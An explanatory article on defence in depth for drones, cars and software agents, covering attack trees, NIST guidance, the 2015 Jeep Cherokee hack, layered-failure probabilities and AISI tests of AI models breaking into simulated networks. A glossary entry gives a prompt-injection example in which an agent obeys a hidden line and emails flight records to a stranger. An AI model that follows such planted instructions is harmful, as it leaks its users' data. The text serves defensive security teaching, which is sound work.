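# Defence in depth for autonomous systems: making break-ins harder and limiting the damage when one succeeds

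## The two goals and the machines they apply to

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several separate defences, called layers, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces others before causing serious harm. Security engineers apply it to office networks and power stations, and also to autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that act without a person approving each action. Driverless cars, drones and warehouse robots are autonomous systems, and so are software agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out each step on a computer.

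The defenders of such systems have two goals, penetration resistance and damage limitation. Penetration resistance is the effort, skill and time an attacker needs to gain a first foothold, meaning control of any one part of the system. A drone that accepts only software digitally signed by its maker has more penetration resistance than one that accepts any file. Damage limitation means reducing the harm an attacker can do after gaining a foothold. If the computer that handles a drone's pictures cannot command the motors, an intruder there can steal pictures but cannot crash the drone.

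Ron Ross works on this subject at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes much of the standard guidance on computer security. He compared the two goals to protecting a house in an interview for Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021). He said homeowners used to rely on a front-door lock, perhaps with a deadbolt and window bars. He said they should keep these and also put a safe in every room.

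### Why neither goal replaces the other

The harm an owner should expect in a year is roughly the number of break-ins multiplied by the average harm from each. Halving either number halves the result, so based on this estimate alone, an owner could pursue whichever of the two goals is cheaper.

Nobody knows the first number. Complex systems contain an effectively unlimited supply of flaws that their owners cannot know about, as Ross put it in CyberScoop's *NIST engineering guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*. A single new discovery can suddenly make a difficult break-in easy, and an owner who spent the whole security budget on preventing break-ins then has nothing to limit the damage. Some attackers also bypass those defences. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) describes intruders who tamper with the tools that turn source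 code into a working program, so the malicious code never appears in the source code that programmers check. The maker then unknowingly signs the compromised program, and the drone's signature check accepts it.

Limiting damage is not enough on its own, because some harm happens in the first part an intruder reaches. An intruder who breaks into the part that stores pictures can take them, however well the motors are protected. The barriers inside a machine are hardware and software with flaws of their own, and easy break-ins give many attackers many chances to look for those flaws. Some parts also have little protection behind them. For example, an intruder who starts in the computer that drives the motors can cause a crash without crossing another barrier, unless the designers have added a separate device that can overrule that computer. Such a part needs strong protection at its own entrance.

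### The parts of an autonomous machine

Most autonomous machines have the same basic parts. The table lists them alongside those of the example drone, an invented machine that inspects bridges and power lines as one of a fleet of 1,000.

| Part | What it does | In the example drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure the surroundings and the machine's own movement | Camera, satellite-navigation receiver, motion sensors |
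| Planning computer | Works out where to go and what to do next | Mission computer |
| Motion controller | Turns the plan into steady movement | Flight computer |
| Actuators | Produce the movement | Four electric motors with propellers |
| Radio links | Carry commands and data between the machine and the outside | Long-range radio link; maintenance Wi-Fi for use on the ground |
| Update channel | Delivers new software | Files from the fleet server, over either link |
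| Fleet server | Assigns jobs, collects records and distributes software | One server for all 1,000 drones |

An ordinary inspection uses nearly all of them. The fleet server sends a job over the radio link, such as photographing the north side of a bridge. The mission computer plans a route and passes the flight computer short instructions, such as a point to reach and a speed. Many times a second, the flight computer compares the drone's measured position and tilt with those instructions and adjusts the four motors. Meanwhile, the mission computer checks the camera's pictures for cracks and may send the drone back for a closer look without anyone's approval. After landing, a technician connects a laptop to the maintenance Wi-Fi to read the flight records or install new software.

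In its first design, the drone has few internal defences. The camera and both computers share one internal network, and the flight computer carries out any correctly formatted command it receives over that network, whoever sent it.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can send it data or commands. The drone's attack surface includes the radio link and the Wi-Fi. Less obviously, it also includes the camera and the navigation receiver, since an outsider can put a misleading picture in front of the camera or broadcast a false signal to the receiver. Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised part to others, for example from the Wi-Fi to the mission computer and then to the flight computer.

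A software agent has similar parts but no physical body. The documents and web pages it reads take the place of sensors, the language model does the planning, and the programs it can run, such as an email client or a payment system, are its actuators.

### How such a machine differs from an office network

Much of the advice on computer security was developed around offices, where defenders have more time to respond than they would with a moving machine. An analyst who takes ten minutes to read an alert and decide that it is genuine has responded quickly by office standards, but in that time a driverless car at 108 kilometres an hour would travel 18 kilometres. The harm is also physical, so restoring a backup cannot undo it. Researchers showed in 2015 that such attacks were possible when they took remote control of a moving Jeep Cherokee.

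There may be no analyst either. Many machines of this kind are highly autonomous and have little human interaction, as Ross and colleagues observe, and some work with no network connection for long periods. They also tend to have less storage, processing power and bandwidth than office computers, which limits how much monitoring software they can run. An intruder can therefore stay hidden more easily. Even in ordinary organisations, Ross and colleagues report cases where months or years passed between a break-in and its discovery.

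Autonomous machines can also be dangerous to switch off. An administrator who suspects a laptop has been compromised can disconnect it, and if the suspicion is wrong, someone loses an afternoon's work. If the example drone's motors stop at a height of 45 metres, it hits the ground about three seconds later at nearly 30 metres a second, ignoring air resistance. A car that halts in the fast lane is little safer. Designers therefore give each machine a safe state, the condition it moves to when it can no longer rely on its own control. For the car this might mean stopped at the roadside, and for the drone landed on clear ground. Reaching a safe state takes working sensors, motors and software, so at least some of the machine's control has to survive the attack.

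Finally, all 1,000 drones run the same software. An attacker who spends six months finding a way into one can use it on every other drone that they can reach. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one flaw or event defeats several layers or machines at once. An office with many identical laptops has the same weakness, but a compromised drone can also cause physical damage because it flies. Uniformity helps the defender in one way, because a single fix repairs the whole fleet. But the fix travels through the update channel, which makes the fleet server a very attractive target.

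### From fortified lines to NIST's strategy

The term "defence in depth" comes from warfare, where an army places several defensive lines one behind another. An attacker who breaks through the first line reaches the second weakened, and the defender gains time to respond. Designers of nuclear power stations applied the same idea to accidents. They put metal cladding around the fuel, a steel vessel and a closed cooling circuit around the core, and in many designs a containment building around all of it. Each barrier is meant to hold radioactive material if the barriers inside it fail.

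Computer specialists reached a related conclusion in 1970, when a US Defense Science Board task force wrote in what is now known as the Ware Report that "software safeguards alone are not sufficient". It also wanted physical, personnel and administrative safeguards.

Safety methods need some changes to work against an intruder, because an intruder chooses which fault occurs. Ross and colleagues give the example of a checksum, a short number calculated from a file and recalculated later to detect changes. A simple checksum catches accidental damage well, but an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. The defender therefore needs a cryptographic version with a digital signature, which the attacker cannot forge without the secret key. Similarly, a backup server protects against a broken disk, but if it has the same architecture as the main server, malicious software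 that takes over one can take over the other.

NIST set out its own form of defence in depth in Special Publication 800-172. In the first edition, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, divided the strategy into penetration-resistant architecture, damage-limiting operations, and design for cyber resiliency and survivability. Ross and Pillitteri (2025), in the public draft of a revision under the same title, define the components more fully:

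- Penetration-resistant architecture limits an adversary's opportunities to compromise a system and to remain there. On the example drone, the signature check on updates belongs here.
- Damage-limiting operations are procedures that help an organisation detect successful break-ins and limit their effects, including the effects of those it never detects. The drone's owner might watch for strange commands from a mission computer and withdraw that drone from service.
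- Cyber resiliency is the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other trouble. The drone would still fly home with an intruder in its mission computer.

The everyday term "damage limitation" covers the second component and much of the third. Ross and Pillitteri advise organisations to balance their chosen requirements across all three, because choosing from only one could leave them with a lopsided response to a capable attacker. The final revision, by Pillitteri and Ross (2026), replaced the 2021 edition in May 2026. According to NIST, the changes include broader requirements on dividing networks and on supplier security.

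Publication 800-172 applies only partly to drones. It covers sensitive government information on the computers of contractors and other outside organisations, and it recommends measures such as a security operations centre, a team that monitors systems and responds to alarms. Such a team can protect the other 999 drones after the first attack, but it can't help a falling drone in the three seconds before it hits the ground. Designers of machines that move therefore have to build in more of the damage limitation before the machine sets off.

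The companion guide, Special Publication 800-160 Volume 2, is closer to that task because it deals with engineering and covers machines as well as office systems. When NIST released the first draft, Ross told CyberScoop that the profession had been "too focused on penetration resistance". The first edition was *Developing cyber resilient systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2019), and the latest revision dates from December 2021. It describes 14 techniques, including dividing a system into segments, restricting privileges and using varied components so that one flaw does not defeat them all. Many of the techniques work whether or not anyone has noticed the intruder, so they suit unattended machines.

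The techniques have drawbacks. One suggestion is to reload a machine's software periodically from a trusted copy, which removes malicious code. Ross and colleagues add that this is possible only if the owner can accept the interruption. The example drone could reload every night in its hangar, but a driverless taxi would have to leave the road and lose fares. They also warn that combining spare components with varied ones enlarges the attack surface. A second flight computer of a different make may keep the drone in the air when the first fails, but it also gives attackers more software to search for flaws. The two goals can therefore conflict, and the designer has to choose between them.

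In the guide, Ross and colleagues also assume that the adversary will get in and stay for a long time, because they have in mind an advanced persistent threat, the security term for a skilled, well-funded attacker who keeps trying. That is a sensible basis for planning a fleet that inspects power lines. But the assumption isn't based on a measured break-in rate, and the owner of a single farm drone might reasonably spend most of a small budget on keeping attackers out.

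### Other basic terms

The remaining terms come from several branches of engineering. Most of the illustrations use the example drone.

| Term | Plain meaning | Small illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | A part of the software that can reach other parts only through permitted channels | The picture-analysis program can pass on a crack's position and nothing else |
| Least privilege | Giving each component only the access its task requires | The camera can send pictures but cannot command the motors |
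| Trusted computing base | The hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold | If a small program keeps the partitions apart, that program and the processor beneath it belong to the base |
| Formal verification | Machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification | A proof that no input makes the message-reading program write outside its own memory |
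| CAN bus | The shared internal network over which a vehicle's controllers exchange messages, in its basic form without checking the sender | In a car, a compromised radio unit sends a message that looks as if it came from the brake controller |
| Run-time monitor | A small program that checks a controller's commands and overrides unsafe ones | It blocks a command to dive when the drone is five metres above the ground |
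| Red team | Testers hired to attack a system as a real adversary would | They park outside the hangar and try to get in through the Wi-Fi |
| Assumed-breach test | A test in which the attackers are given a foothold, to measure containment alone | The owner hands them the mission computer's password and sees whether they can reach the motors |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material a language model reads, which it then follows as if its user had given them | A software agent summarising a maintenance log finds a line telling it to email the flight records to a stranger, and does so |
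| Assurance case | A written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use | The owner argues, with test results, that the drone is safe enough to fly over an open road |

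## Listing the harms to prevent and the paths an intruder could take

Designers cannot protect every part of a machine equally well, so they start by identifying which parts could cause serious harm and how an intruder could reach them. This is easiest to do backwards, from the harm to the entrance, because designers who start from the entrances tend to collect a long list of possible flaws without knowing which ones matter.

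### Working back from the harm

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the outcomes that the owner cannot accept.
2. For each outcome, list the commands that could cause it.
3. For each command, list every component able to issue it.
4. For each component, list every outside input that can reach it, including inputs that arrive through other components.

For the example drone, one unacceptable outcome is hitting someone on the ground. Commands that could cause this include stopping the motors in mid-air and flying to a point just above a busy road. Whether a command is dangerous depends on when it arrives, since every normal landing ends with the motors stopping. *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) analyses a drone mission in this way, and therefore adds a stage to identify the conditions that make each command hazardous. The greatest threat to that mission was denial-of-service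 attacks, which stop a system or its communications from working. A command that never arrives can also do harm, so the second list should include missing commands.

The third step often adds unexpected components to the list. In the drone's first design, the list includes the camera as well as the flight computer and the mission computer, because the flight computer accepts commands from anything on the internal network. A designer who considered only what each component is meant to do would leave the camera out.

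The fourth step has to cover more than network connections. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) includes an analysis of attacks on a drone that rates three paths as highly feasible: disturbing the motion sensor with electromagnetic interference, sending false satellite-navigation signals, and tampering with the position signals that drones in a group send each other. None of these requires breaking into a computer. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) describes some less obvious paths. In one demonstration, attackers sent fake requests to a drone's charging system to disrupt its voltage. In another, they remotely altered design files so that the manufacturer would produce faulty parts.

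Carmakers have a standard process for this called threat analysis and risk assessment, which some countries require by law. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes how analysts first identify the possible damage, then the threats and paths that could lead to it. They rate how feasible each path is and how bad the result would be for safety, finances, operations and privacy, then combine the two ratings into a risk level.

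### Recording the paths in an attack tree

A long list of paths is hard to compare, so analysts often draw it as an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The thief's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. The branches below it are ways to do that, such as picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting the safe open. The thief needs only one of these, so the cost of opening the safe is the cost of the cheapest one. Other steps only work together. To overhear the combination, the thief has to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so the analyst adds the costs of those two steps.

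The table below does this for the goal of making the example drone hit someone. All the prices are invented.

| Route | Steps, all of them necessary | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance Wi-Fi | Wait near the hangar unnoticed ($2,000); break into the mission computer ($40,000); work out the flight computer's command format ($18,000) | $60,000 |
| False navigation signal | Buy a transmitter ($10,000); pay a skilled operator to follow the drone ($70,000) | $80,000 |
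| Fleet server | Break into the owner's office network ($50,000); reach the fleet server from there ($45,000); send the drone on a dangerous job ($5,000) | $100,000 |

The attacker can achieve the goal for $60,000 by taking the Wi-Fi route. If the owner improves the Wi-Fi login until breaking into the mission computer costs $540,000, the Wi-Fi route will cost $560,000. But the cost of achieving the goal will rise only to $80,000, because the attacker can switch to the false navigation signal. The same thing happens in Schneier's example of a safe. Raising the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of opening the safe to only $60,000, because another attack is available at that price.

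A tree can also show that people are worrying about the wrong part of a system. Users of the email encryption program PGP once debated how long its keys should be. Schneier's tree for PGP showed that an attacker would find it much easier to record what the user typed than to break the key.

Analysts always miss some attacks. Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add to, and repeating this, perhaps over several months. The prices are estimates, and they change as attacks get easier, so the owner has to recalculate the tree from time to time.

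### The Jeep Cherokee attack of 2015

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego gave the first public demonstrations of this kind of attack on cars, showing that someone who could put messages on a car's CAN bus could stop the engine and affect the brakes. Critics answered that an attacker with that much access could simply cut a cable. The following year the same groups got in remotely by three routes, including the radio's music player and Bluetooth. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek later demonstrated attacks on a Ford and a Toyota by connecting to them directly, and the industry again objected that they had needed physical access. The two then set out to attack an unaltered car remotely.

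Valasek and Miller chose which car to hack by asking much the same questions as a defender would. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes how they compared a large number of vehicles by attack surface, by how hard it would be to get messages from there to the safety-critical controllers, and by what those controllers could physically do. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three that looked most suitable.

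They got in through the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. Some of these units had services open to connections from the Sprint mobile network, according to *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes details of software flaws. Closing those services, or blocking the connections in the mobile network, would have stopped the attack at this point. Fiat Chrysler later did both, closing the services with a software update and blocking the connections with a change that took effect on 23 July 2015 and required nothing from owners.

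Control of the head unit did not immediately give Miller and Valasek control of the car. A gateway chip inside the unit, between its main processor and the Jeep's two CAN buses, prevented the processor from sending arbitrary messages. But the chip had no signature check to verify who had written new software, so they were able to reprogram it. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, doubts that he and Valasek would have continued if the chip had checked signatures. Other researchers later got past the gateway in a Tesla Model S in the same way, and Tesla then added the check.

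Once they controlled the gateway chip, they could send messages to controllers on both buses. The steering was on the same bus as the radio, and controllers on a basic CAN bus cannot verify which device sent a message. A second gateway, with software that the head unit could not change, could have blocked all but the few messages a radio needs to send.

The controllers then carried out the commands. Electric steering accepts commands over the bus because features such as automatic parking need it to. The CERT Coordination Center quotes a report in *WIRED* that the researchers could stop the engine and disable the brakes at lower speeds, but could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. That suggests some controllers were checking whether a command suited the car's speed. Miller writes that after further research the two could affect steering and braking at speed, so the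 checks were not enough. A steering controller with an independent measurement of speed would have been harder to fool.

The Jeep also had no way to detect the attacks. Miller and Valasek attacked it successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its controllers tens of times, and it never reported a problem to Chrysler. Detection might not have protected the first car, but it could have warned Chrysler before an attacker reached many others.

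Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles, including Jeeps, Ram pickups and the Dodge Viper. Miller says he could have compromised any one of them from his living room, as long as it was switched on. The company said it knew of no criminal use of the attack.

Looking back, Miller concluded that cars need no fundamentally new security ideas and that manufacturers could borrow established methods from office networks, such as reducing the attack surface, verifying software, separating networks and detecting unusual behaviour. Each corresponds to something the Jeep lacked. He also complained that outsiders could not find out how many manufacturers had adopted these methods, and that few other researchers had taken up similar work.

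His remark about the signature check needs some caution, though, because a government that wanted to disable a particular person's car might have carried on past the point where two researchers with a limited budget might have stopped.

### Choosing the attacker to plan for

The owner has to decide which attackers the machine should withstand. Attackers differ in money, skill, access and willingness to take risks, and Schneier suggests using these differences to rule out parts of the attack tree. For example, a criminal gang may pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while a bored graduate student probably won't bribe anyone.

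The standard method for cars measures the effort an attack requires by five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity, and equipment. Sending the drone a false navigation signal takes some equipment and a short window while the drone is within range. Breaking into the fleet server takes more expertise, but the attacker can do it from another country and try again the next day. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* also describes a simpler method, which rates an attack as more feasible the farther away the attacker can be. This method is quick to apply but ignores skill, so it would give an amateur and an intelligence service the same rating.

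After the Jeep attack, the CERT Coordination Center told vehicle manufacturers to plan for skilled and possibly well-funded attackers. NIST's engineering guide makes the same assumption. Even the owner of a single farm drone may need to plan for such attackers if the drone runs the same software as thousands of others.

Physical access is easier to get than owners may expect. A patient attacker could buy a drone of the same model, or pick one up after a crash, and take it apart in private. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) covers the equivalent problem in cars, where attackers connect to a chip's test interfaces, disturb the chip so that it makes errors, or work out secret keys from side effects such as its power use. Under the paper's rating rule, a designer cannot claim that a chip resists such attacks without the required evidence. Resistance matters a great deal if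 all 1,000 drones hold the same secret key, because one stolen drone would then give an attacker the key to the rest.

Some hardware attacks are not worth considering yet because an intruder has a simpler path. Breier and Hou compare paths using the effort factors to find these cases. For example, if technicians have written the Wi-Fi password on the hangar wall, an intruder doesn't need a laboratory to extract it from a chip. The laboratory attack should still stay in the tree, because it becomes relevant again once the password is removed from the wall.

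Insiders start partway along a path. A technician already has the Wi-Fi password, and an administrator of the fleet server can send any drone anywhere. The analyst can represent an insider by setting the cost of the steps they can skip to zero and recalculating. An outsider who steals the administrator's password has the same access, so the owner should plan for attacks that start from it even if every employee is honest. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) names credentials, cloud services and update channels as likely targets for attackers of robots and autonomous vehicles.

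A supplier can be dishonest or, more probably, compromised without knowing it, like the maker that signs a tampered update. Malicious code can also arrive inside a new camera. Few owners can inspect all their suppliers, but they can ask what the camera could do if its maker had been compromised. In the drone's first design, a compromised camera could fly the drone.

### How cheap AI-driven attacks change the choice

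Some owners have been relatively safe because attacking them was not worth the money. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that taking a program apart, building an attack and testing it cost about the same whether ten people use the program or ten million, so attackers have concentrated on popular systems. AI agents reduce these fixed costs, so attacks on obscure and badly maintained software can become profitable, including attacks on the small computers built into machines.

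The evidence for this is growing, though it does not yet cover a complete attack on a vehicle. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents and a single general workflow to look for flaws in Windows drivers, operating systems, web applications and firmware, the built-in software of devices. An attacker who finds a flaw must then turn it into a working attack. In *ExploitGym* (2026), AI agents did this for a "non-trivial fraction" of real flaws, including some in the core of an operating system, but not reliably across all targets.

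The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In both tests, the models started with access to the network, and nobody was defending it.

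AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It spent five months on the work and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* counts 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

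An attacker could not expect the same result for $168, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with such attacks. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at first. The range had automatic protection software but no security team watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results should not count as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

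None of these ranges contained a vehicle. Miller and Valasek had to buy a Jeep and work out what its controllers' messages meant, and someone attacking drones may also need radio equipment and a place close enough to use it. A model that does well against Windows servers may be much worse at attacking vehicles. The AISI range most like a physical machine is Cooling Tower, a simulated cooling system that is still very different from a drone in flight. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network and failed in April, but its newer checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in May.

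The results are more informative about the fleet server, an ordinary computer that an intruder might reach through the office network. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports NCSC figures showing that in 88% of incidents at large organisations, the attacker came in through a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a valid account or a remote-access service. A company that runs drones may well be exposed to all four.

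The owner can test the effect by recalculating the drone's attack tree on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of software work to a tenth (an invented figure) and leaves the cost of being at the site unchanged. The false navigation signal still costs $80,000, and the Wi-Fi route with its improved login costs $57,800. The fleet-server route falls from $100,000 to $10,000 and becomes the cheapest. It was the most expensive of the original three routes and is now the one to worry about most, since it also lets an attacker reach all 1,000 drones from anywhere.

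Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, has said that AI has not brought new ways to attack and that the danger comes from exploiting old weaknesses on a huge scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The attack tree would then keep the same branches, but each would cost less to attempt. Zero Energy's builders had not planted a route, yet the models found one in every completed run. Owners should therefore expect attackers to find, at little expense, paths that are missing from their trees. They can use the same kind of AI agent to look for those paths first, but they will also need defences that work against an intruder who takes an unlisted route.

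There is little reason to limit these assumptions to government-funded attackers. Haigh expects openly downloadable models, whose users can remove the safeguards, to match the Astra models' abilities during 2027. A drone that goes on sale that year may still be flying years later. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

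### The example drone's harms and paths

The drone's owner plans for a criminal group with capable AI tools, enough money to buy a drone and take it apart, and one stolen employee password. The owner also assumes that any one supplier may be compromised. The plan does not cover someone shooting at the drone, since better software would not help much.

The table below starts from each harm and works back to the paths an intruder could take to cause it. Some harms involve no dangerous movement. For example, an intruder could alter inspection pictures to hide a crack in a bridge while the drone flies normally. Every path to a crash passes through the flight computer, so a separate check on the commands it sends to the motors would help against most of these paths, including some that nobody has thought of. The check would not catch a false navigation signal if it relied on the same receiver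 as the flight computer.

| Harm | Path | Possible barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Drone hits someone | Maintenance Wi-Fi → mission computer → flight computer → motors | Stronger Wi-Fi login; limits on the commands the flight computer accepts; separate check before the motors |
| Drone hits someone | False navigation signal → receiver → flight computer → motors | Comparison of the reported position with the motion sensors |
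| Many drones crash | Stolen password → fleet server → jobs or software for all drones → flight computers → motors | Second person's approval for fleet-wide changes; signing key kept off the server; no-fly limits stored on each drone |
| Thief obtains pictures of a power station | Maintenance Wi-Fi → mission computer | Encrypted storage; deletion after each job |
| Engineers miss a crack in a bridge | Compromised supplier → camera software → altered pictures | Repeat inspections of some bridges with another maker's camera |

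## Calculating what each layer of defence is worth

The drone's owner now has a list of possible barriers but cannot afford them all. To choose among them, the owner can use rough probabilities to estimate how much each one reduces the chance of harm, then compare that with its price.

### Multiplying the chances

To cause serious harm, an intruder has to get in, reach a critical part and do the damage from there. The chance of all this happening is a product:

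chance of harm = chance of entry × chance of reaching a critical part after entry × chance of harm after reaching it

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intruder gets into one of the 1,000 drones this year. An intruder who gets in has a 10% chance of reaching the flight computer, and one who reaches it has a 50% chance of making the drone hit someone. The yearly chance of such an accident is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

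Halving any one factor halves the result, here to 0.5%, as in the simpler estimate of break-ins times average harm. The owner should therefore spend first on the factor that is cheapest to halve. This holds even if the original estimates were badly wrong, provided the new measure does halve its factor. The table gives three options, with invented prices.

| Measure | Factor it halves | Chance of harm afterwards | Cost a year |
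|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger Wi-Fi login | Entry, from 20% to 10% | 0.5% | $8,000 |
| Filter on messages to the flight computer | Reaching the flight computer, from 10% to 5% | 0.5% | $15,000 |
| Parachutes that open by themselves in a fall | Harm after that, from 50% to 25% | 0.5% | $30,000 |

If an accident would cost the owner $4 million, a 1% chance of one each year means an expected annual loss of $40,000, and halving that chance saves $20,000 a year. The parachutes cost more than that. The login and the filter each cost less, but buying both makes no financial sense, because once the login has cut the expected loss to $20,000, the filter would save only $10,000 a year, less than its $15,000 cost. People underneath the drones might still want both, since this calculation includes only the owner's money.

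The second and third factors apply only to intruders who have passed the previous stage, and a new barrier can change who those intruders are. Suppose the 20% chance of entry consists of 16% for amateurs and 4% for experts. Once inside, amateurs have a 5% chance of reaching the flight computer and experts have a 30% chance, which gives the average of 10%. A login that stops every amateur and no experts cuts the chance of entry to 4%. All the remaining intruders are experts, so the new risk is 0.04 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.6%. An owner who leaves the second factor at 10% will wrongly calculate it as 0.2%.

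Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is the proper tool for describing an owner's uncertainty about when the next successful attack will come. Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all because attackers act deliberately, but the owner still doesn't know when an attack will succeed. The estimates are mainly useful for comparing designs, since one design may be better than another across a wide range of plausible figures. Littlewood and Strigini don't expect them to give accurate predictions.

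### Layers that fail together

Suppose two barriers stand between the mission computer and the motors, and each fails against 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, meaning that one barrier's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both fail against 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks.

Now suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared flaw, such as a bug in the same message-reading code. This flaw defeats both barriers in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. The other failures, 9% for each barrier, coincide by chance in 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81% of attacks. In total, both barriers fail in 1.81% of attacks, nearly twice the risk the owner expected.

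Shared failures matter more as the barriers improve. If each barrier fails against only 1% of attacks, two independent barriers would both fail against 0.01%. If a tenth of each barrier's failures are shared, both fail against about 0.11%, which is 11 times as many. With barriers that each fail against 10% of attacks, adding a third that contains the same bug lowers the combined failure rate from 1.81% to 1.07%. Adding more barriers with that bug can't bring the rate below 1%, so the owner would do better to replace the shared code.

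Layers can also share a sensor. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of failures in computer-controlled machines, describes an attack in which a sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope give false readings of its rotation. These corrupt the drone's estimate of its own movement, and then the commands that keep it level. The attack could defeat two safety checks, even from different companies, if both relied on that gyroscope.

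Littlewood and Strigini use a more general formula for two layers, A and B:

chance that both fail = (chance that A fails × chance that B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two layers tend to fail against the same attacks. Suppose half of all attacks come by radio and half come in files, and two intrusion detectors each miss 10% of attacks overall. If their misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If both miss 20% of the radio attacks and none of the files, 4% of the radio attacks get past both, which is 2% of all attacks, so the covariance is +1%. If one detector misses only radio attacks and the other misses only files, no attack gets past both, which is better than independence, and the covariance is −1%.

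The two best detectors may therefore make a poor pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack, and choosing each layer to be strong where the others are weak.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming is one way to avoid shared flaws. Different people write the same program without consulting each other, and the machine runs all the versions and follows the majority. Early calculations of the method's benefits assumed that the versions would fail independently.

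*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

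Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, that would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared at both universities. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

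Separate versions still helped a great deal, though far less than if their failures had been independent. According to the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million tests, while two picked at random both failed on about 13. With independent failures, the second figure would have been about 0.4.

Knight and Leveson were careful about how far this result extends, since the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved one problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between programs that must be extremely reliable. If two independent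 programs each fail once in a million runs, it would take about a trillion runs to see them fail together once.

The cost of extra versions used to discourage most projects. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But if students at two universities made the same mistakes, ten versions written by one language model may well share mistakes too.

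### Losses across a fleet

An average can obscure how losses are spread over time. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed by an attack in any year. The owner of 1,000 drones would then lose one a year on average.

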